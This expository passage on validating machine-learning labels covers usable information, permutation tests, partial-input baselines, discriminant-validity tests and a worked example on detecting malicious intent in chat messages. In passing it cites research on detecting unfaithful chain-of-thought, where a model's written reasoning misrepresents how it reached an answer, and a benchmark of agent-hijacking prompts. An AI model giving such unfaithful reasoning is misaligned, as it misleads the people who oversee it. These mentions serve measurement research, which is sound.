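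Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on which models are available. For a family of models V, the usable information that input X carries about label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy that a model in the family V can reach without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with the input. The difference between them is the usable information, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. If the family includes every possible function, this equals Shannon information. An encrypted message contains almost no usable information for real models, and decrypting it creates some, whereas processing the input can never increase Shannon information.

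*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) estimates usable information by fine-tuning a model twice, once with the real inputs and once with blank ones, and taking the difference between the two cross-entropies on held-out examples. If 5% of the people who send the bare lock question mean harm, both cross-entropies are 0.29 bits, so the usable information is zero, even though calling everyone harmless is 95% accurate.

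In the earlier example with three versions of the message, the cross-entropy falls from 0.31 bits without the text to 0.22 with it, so the text supplies about 0.09 bits of information about the label. A little of this comes from the phrase "it's my own flat", which had no effect on the Bayes error.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also score individual examples by how much the input raises the log-probability of the recorded label. A negative score means the input made the label seem less likely. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, some of the lowest scores belonged to sentences the researchers considered mislabelled, such as "Cynthia chewed", which was labelled "ungrammatical".

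Hidden variables can also produce negative scores. In the three-message example, the bare question scores about −0.9 bits when a burglar sends it, because the wording makes harm seem less likely, even though the label "harmful" is correct. A developer can use these scores to choose which examples to check, but not to determine what is wrong with them.

Estimates of usable information also depend on how long the model is trained. In one experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, the estimates were lowest after ten passes through the training data, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had started assigning lower probability to the correct labels before they started predicting wrong ones.

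### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test checks whether a model predicts a label better than chance. The developer shuffles the labels many times and measures the model's accuracy on each shuffled version. If very few shuffles give an accuracy as high as the real labels do, the model's accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, study this test and a second one, which shuffles each feature's values among examples of the same class to show whether a classifier relies on how features occur together.

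A model can pass the first test easily and still be wrong most of the time. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that uses brain recordings to predict which of ten digits a person is saying silently. The classifier was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test examples, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers shuffled the test labels 100,000 times, and at most 1% of the shuffles gave an accuracy of 12.3% or more. The recordings therefore contain some information about the digits, but the test does not measure how much better another classifier could do.

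A permutation test also cannot rule out artifacts, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the artifacts too, as Wu and Zhang's study of faces showed. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) makes the same mistake as Wu and Zhang. Its network predicted people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans, but failed when the researchers shuffled the scores. The paper concludes that the original result reflects "genuine neuroanatomical signal, rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations".

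*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) shows what the permutation test can miss. EEG recordings measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Using features from any of five pretrained models, a simple classifier could tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If one dataset had supplied all the patients and the other all the healthy people, the classifier would have seemed to diagnose the disease perfectly by recognizing the dataset, and it would have passed the permutation test.

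### Predictability and validity

The other methods would not expose this problem either, because they measure only how predictable the recorded label is. If photographs labelled "criminal" and "non-criminal" come from different archives, a picture's nearest neighbour may come from the same archive and so have the same label. The estimated Bayes error will then be low and the usable information high. Annotators who share a stereotype also lower the Bayes error estimated from soft labels. In the dialect example, each soft label would be 0 or 1, so the estimate would be zero.

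Ethayarajh and colleagues found signs of a similar weakness in a dataset for detecting hate speech. For BERT, the posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the labels. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. A model could therefore predict many of the labels from those words alone, and might miss hateful posts that don't contain them.

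An estimate of the Bayes error can be low even when the labels are wrong. Ushio and colleagues collected 32,829 submissions to ICLR, an AI conference, and used reviewers' average scores as soft labels and the final decisions as recorded labels. They describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one, but the data show only which papers the conference accepted, not which were good. If the conference had always accepted the papers with the highest scores, the estimate would be close to zero even if the reviewers had preferred the worse papers.

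A low estimated ceiling on accuracy can mean either that the input lacks the necessary information or that the method is too weak to find it. In Zare's study, five pretrained EEG models distinguished between healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.68. Simple, long-established measurements of the same recordings reached 0.73, so the recordings contained more information than the pretrained models' scores indicated. A developer who gets a low estimate should try very different methods on the same input. If they all do poorly, it becomes more likely that the input lacks the information, and a better input may help more than a larger model.

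## Testing what a predictable label measures

A high estimate of predictability shows that something in the input predicts the label, but it doesn't identify what. To find out, a developer can remove the part of the input that should matter and train a model, called a partial-input baseline, on the rest. If this model predicts the label well, the dataset contains a shortcut.

### Predicting the answer from half the input

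SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs. Given the first sentence, the premise, a model has to decide whether the second, the hypothesis, is definitely true, might be true or is definitely false. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test examples right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, a similar dataset, the same method scored 52–54%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

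The clues came from the workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and had to write one true sentence, one false one, and one that might be true. For the false sentence, workers often used a word such as "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. For the true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For the one that might be true, they added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and added "to catch a stick".

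Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. Deleting the easy examples might not repair the dataset. If a developer removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would become a clue that a hypothesis was not false.

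### Shortcuts spread over both parts

A partial-input baseline can also fail on a dataset that is full of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code letter to each sentence in SNLI. The letter A in the premise means "true" if the hypothesis has a B, "might be true" if it has a D, and "false" if it has an F. Other letters follow the same scheme, so each letter occurs equally often with all three answers. The letters don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100% by reading only the letters.

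They found a milder version in the original data. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with both full sentences. Adding the noun corrected 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example, the noun "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" as false, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to smile. That is a reasonable guess about photographs, but the dataset was meant to test a different inference.

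A baseline's failure therefore rules out only the shortcuts it could have found in the part of the input it saw. Its success shows that a model could ignore the rest of the input, but not that a model trained on the full input does so.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 300 SNLI pairs that simple models had answered correctly. They rewrote each premise to change the correct answer and left the hypothesis alone. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the premise put her in a green field, but true when the new premise put her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer. A model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new answer 76–90% of the time for five of the six possible changes, but only 42% of the time when the answer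 changed from "might be true" to "definitely true".

Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". Their model had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts in its training data. However, it made more mistakes on the edited pairs than on ordinary ones, so the artifacts may still have influenced some answers.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) also looked for a shortcut and then tested whether a model used it. The right answers in a set of multiple-choice training questions came from real documents, and a language model had written the wrong ones. Surface statistics distinguished the two only weakly, with an AUC of 0.56. Xin trained one model on these questions and another on paraphrased versions that removed the difference. When a wrong option kept its original style, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7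 for the second, so training on the original data had not increased reliance on style. But the training was very short, and both models answered only 28–30% of the original four-option questions correctly. They had hardly learned the task, so they may not have had time to learn a weak shortcut either.

### Answering questions about missing images

Partial-input baselines have become a common check on tests of whether AI models understand images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it outscored the leading image-reading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

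A model can answer without the image because it knows a lot about the world or because it has learned the habits of the question writers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated these in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by scoring a text-only model before and after training it on a benchmark's questions. They trained it on four fifths of the questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every question. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for example, that more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of exam questions, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from general knowledge. Varying the answers would help with VSI-Bench,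 but not with exam questions that a knowledgeable reader can answer without the picture.

Models can also learn to predict preference labels from partial inputs, though the interpretation is less certain. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the first 40–50% of each response scored about as well as those trained on full responses. Raters may have judged responses by their openings, or responses that start well may also tend to continue well.

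### Coston's test of discriminant validity

Removing part of the input works only if the developer knows which part should matter, and a single message may have no such part. The developer can instead choose something the model should not measure and test whether the model's scores predict it better than they predict the intended outcome. This is a test of discriminant validity, which a measure has if it tracks its intended construct better than constructs it should not track.

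Coston turns this into a statistical test. Because the construct itself is unobservable, the test uses one or more acceptable proxies for it, plus an "impermissible" outcome such as race. The model passes if the data provide strong evidence that

average loss on the impermissible outcome > average loss on each acceptable proxy

A model's raw scores predict only one outcome, so Coston first uses held-back data to fit a separate calibration curve for each outcome. One curve converts a score of, say, 0.7 into the probability of passing the bar exam, and another converts the same score into the probability of being white. The test then ranks the outcomes by loss for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than chance would explain.

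Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from applicants' admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three outcomes, it was the worst-predicted of the four for 45.7% of applicants and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. When race was compared with them instead, it was the best-predicted for 91% of applicants, so the test did not establish discriminant validity. A version of the model trained to hide race also did not pass for race.

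The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the applicants were white. If a model gave every applicant the same score, then after calibration it would assign everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would fail the test even though its scores contain no information about anyone. Another of Coston's results fits this explanation. The original model barely predicted whether an applicant came from the highest income group, with an AUC of 0.54, yet its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of applicants, about the same share as were outside that group.

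The AUCs, which do not depend on base rates in this way, give clearer evidence of a problem with race. The model's scores separated applicants by race with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam.

Base rates can also let a bad model pass. In the dialect example, 5% of senders mean harm and 20% write in the dialect. The table shows invented losses for a model that mostly detects the dialect.

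| Outcome | Loss from base rate alone | Loss using the model's score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 0.199 | 0.195 | 2% |
| Dialect | 0.500 | 0.350 | 30% |

The loss is lower for intent, so the model passes Coston's test. But comparing the reductions in loss shows that its scores carry far more information about dialect than about intent. A developer can make this comparison with the same calibrated probabilities.

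Passing the test also doesn't show that the acceptable proxy is any good. Coston applied the test to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, with re-arrest as the acceptable proxy. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race or for being under 25. Even if it had, re-arrest could still be a poor record of crime. Failing the test is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small. Coston also warns developers against repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes.

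Splitting the data is a simpler check when the suspected outcome has only a few values. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined methods for detecting when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Whether the answer was wrong predicted human annotators' verdicts with an AUC of 0.70, at least as well as any of the purpose-built measures. Among wrong answers, none of those measures did detectably better than chance. An AI judge still reached an AUC of 0.68 on these answers, so it was detecting more than whether an answer was wrong.

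These tests need a trained model, but a developer can run them before an expensive training run by training a small trial model on a few thousand examples. If the trial model's scores track dialect, a larger model's scores probably will too when it is trained on the same labels. If the trial model passes, a larger model may still learn shortcuts that the small one could not, so the developer should repeat the tests after the main run.

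### Holding out sources and matching pairs

Testing a model on a source absent from its training data can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, including harmful requests and attempts to hijack AI agents. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so knowing which of these 11 a prompt came from was enough to label it. With training and test prompts from the same datasets, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

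Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a gap, and accuracy on one fell by 25 percentage points. Some of the drop may be due to new kinds of attack rather than broken shortcuts, but either way the ordinary test overstated how well the classifier would work on unfamiliar prompts.

Cleaning the text is a poor substitute for new sources. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. A model given only each article's subject category got every label right, because real and fake articles had different categories. Verma then removed the categories, the agency's name and duplicate articles, but the agency's style remained throughout its articles, and a text classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

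Training and testing on different topics lowered F1 much further, from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the share of fake articles in the test set changed. When Verma restored the original share, F1 was 0.943. A larger neural network did better than the simple classifier on familiar topics and worse on new ones. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, none of the models did much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Short claims differ from news articles in more than their source, but a model that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better.

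Matched pairs, like those in the studies of hip X-rays and reward models, provide a more precise test. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the preferred response in a comparison, changing its formatting, length or tone. If the reward model then prefers the rejected response, the surface change caused the reversal.

The rewrite must not change the correct label. Xin found that wrong answers to programming questions often differed from the right ones by a single symbol, such as "<" in place of ">". A free paraphrase might have corrected the error, so for these questions Xin changed only variable names, comments and layout.

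In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose using rewrites to improve the measurement itself. A language model removes the construct from a text while keeping its topic and style, and the researcher subtracts the new text's score from the original's. This could work for a construct that the text expresses, such as support for a policy, but not for the intention behind the bare question about the lock, because rewriting cannot remove what the words never expressed.

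### Showing annotators more context

A developer can test whether a label depends on missing information by giving annotators that information and counting how many labels change. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups judge whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

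The effect was small across all comments but large among the toxic ones, which were rare. The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group without it missed nine of them. Some of the changes may have come from using different people, since two groups of three annotators would disagree on some comments even if they saw the same text. A third group that also saw no context would have shown how many changes to expect from that alone.

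*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes an experiment in which the same annotators labelled tweets twice, three months apart, first without and then with the preceding tweets in the conversation. The labels changed for 12% of the tweets. The researchers attributed some of these changes to mistakes in one of the rounds and others to comments that were unclear with or without context. In 31% of cases, context did not seem to matter.

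In a larger follow-up by Pavlopoulos's group, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), annotators labelled 10,000 posts with the previous post visible. The researchers compared these labels with earlier ones given without it and calculated how much each post's average toxicity score changed. Context reduced the number of posts labelled toxic, whereas in the 2020 experiment it had increased the number. A developer therefore can't correct for missing context by raising or lowering every score.

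Context that changes some labels also does not necessarily improve a model. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave several classifiers the previous comment and found no improvement, perhaps because too few training examples had labels that depended on it.

### A worked case: malicious intent in single messages

Suppose a developer proposes to train a model to predict from one chat message whether the sender has malicious intent. The figures in this example are invented.

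The developer defines malicious intent as planning, when writing a message, to use the answer to hurt someone. Testing a label against this definition requires evidence from outside the message. The developer recruits 400 people to each hold two conversations with the chatbot on the same topic, one with an assigned harmless purpose and the other with an assigned harmful purpose. Investigators also establish the purposes of a few real users from evidence such as court records. If the developer could get neither kind of evidence, the project should stop, because no later test could distinguish a detector of intent from a detector of suspicious wording.

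Annotators then read the opening message of each of the 800 conversations. They agree with one another 88% of the time, but their majority vote matches the assigned purpose only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As with outsiders' labels for a writer's emotions, their agreement mostly reflects a shared impression. If the developer only needs to decide how much the chatbot should reveal, they should change the target to whether a full answer would materially help an attacker, which annotators can judge from the text. If the goal is to find abusive accounts, intent still matters, and the developer should next look for a better input.

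A second group of annotators sees the same opening messages, and a third sees the whole conversations. The second group's votes differ from the original ones on 10% of the items, and the third group's differ on 27%. The third group's votes match the assigned purpose 76% of the time. The developer therefore drops the plan to use single messages and includes the conversation in the input. If the labels had changed without becoming more accurate, the conversation would have changed only the annotators' impressions. The developer would have had to find other information, such as verified credentials, or abandon the task.

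The 800 conversations are too few for training, so the developer assembles 20,000 more, half from suspended accounts and half from ordinary ones. A trial model labels 96% of held-back conversations correctly, but a partial-input baseline given only message lengths, punctuation and the time of day scores 91%. Any estimate of a performance ceiling would look excellent on this dataset, yet the trial model, like the mugshot classifiers, may be recognising where its examples came from. The developer should discard the dataset and collect both kinds of conversation from the same sources.

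Investigators then use evidence from outside the chats to label 6,000 conversations from four chat services, half malicious and half harmless within each service. A new trial model is right 76% of the time on services it was trained on and 74% of the time on a service held out from training. Accuracy of about 50% on the held-out service would have stopped the project, since the model would have learned nothing that carried over to a new service.

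On the 800 recruited conversations, predicting intent from the new model's scores gives a loss 15% lower than predicting the base rate. For dialect, the loss is 2% lower. If the reduction for dialect had been larger, the developer would have gone back to the data. The matched pairs give a similar result. In 73% of them, the model scores the harmful conversation above the same person's harmless one, and rewriting one of the two in another dialect rarely reverses the order.

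The last check is whether the predictions are good enough for their purpose. Suppose the model catches 74% of malicious senders and wrongly flags 26% of harmless ones, and 5% of real senders are malicious. By the base-rate formula from the forum example, only about 13% of flagged senders are then malicious. A developer who wanted to suspend accounts automatically should stop here, but one who wanted to choose conversations for human review could go on to the main training run if the reviewers can see evidence that the model cannot.
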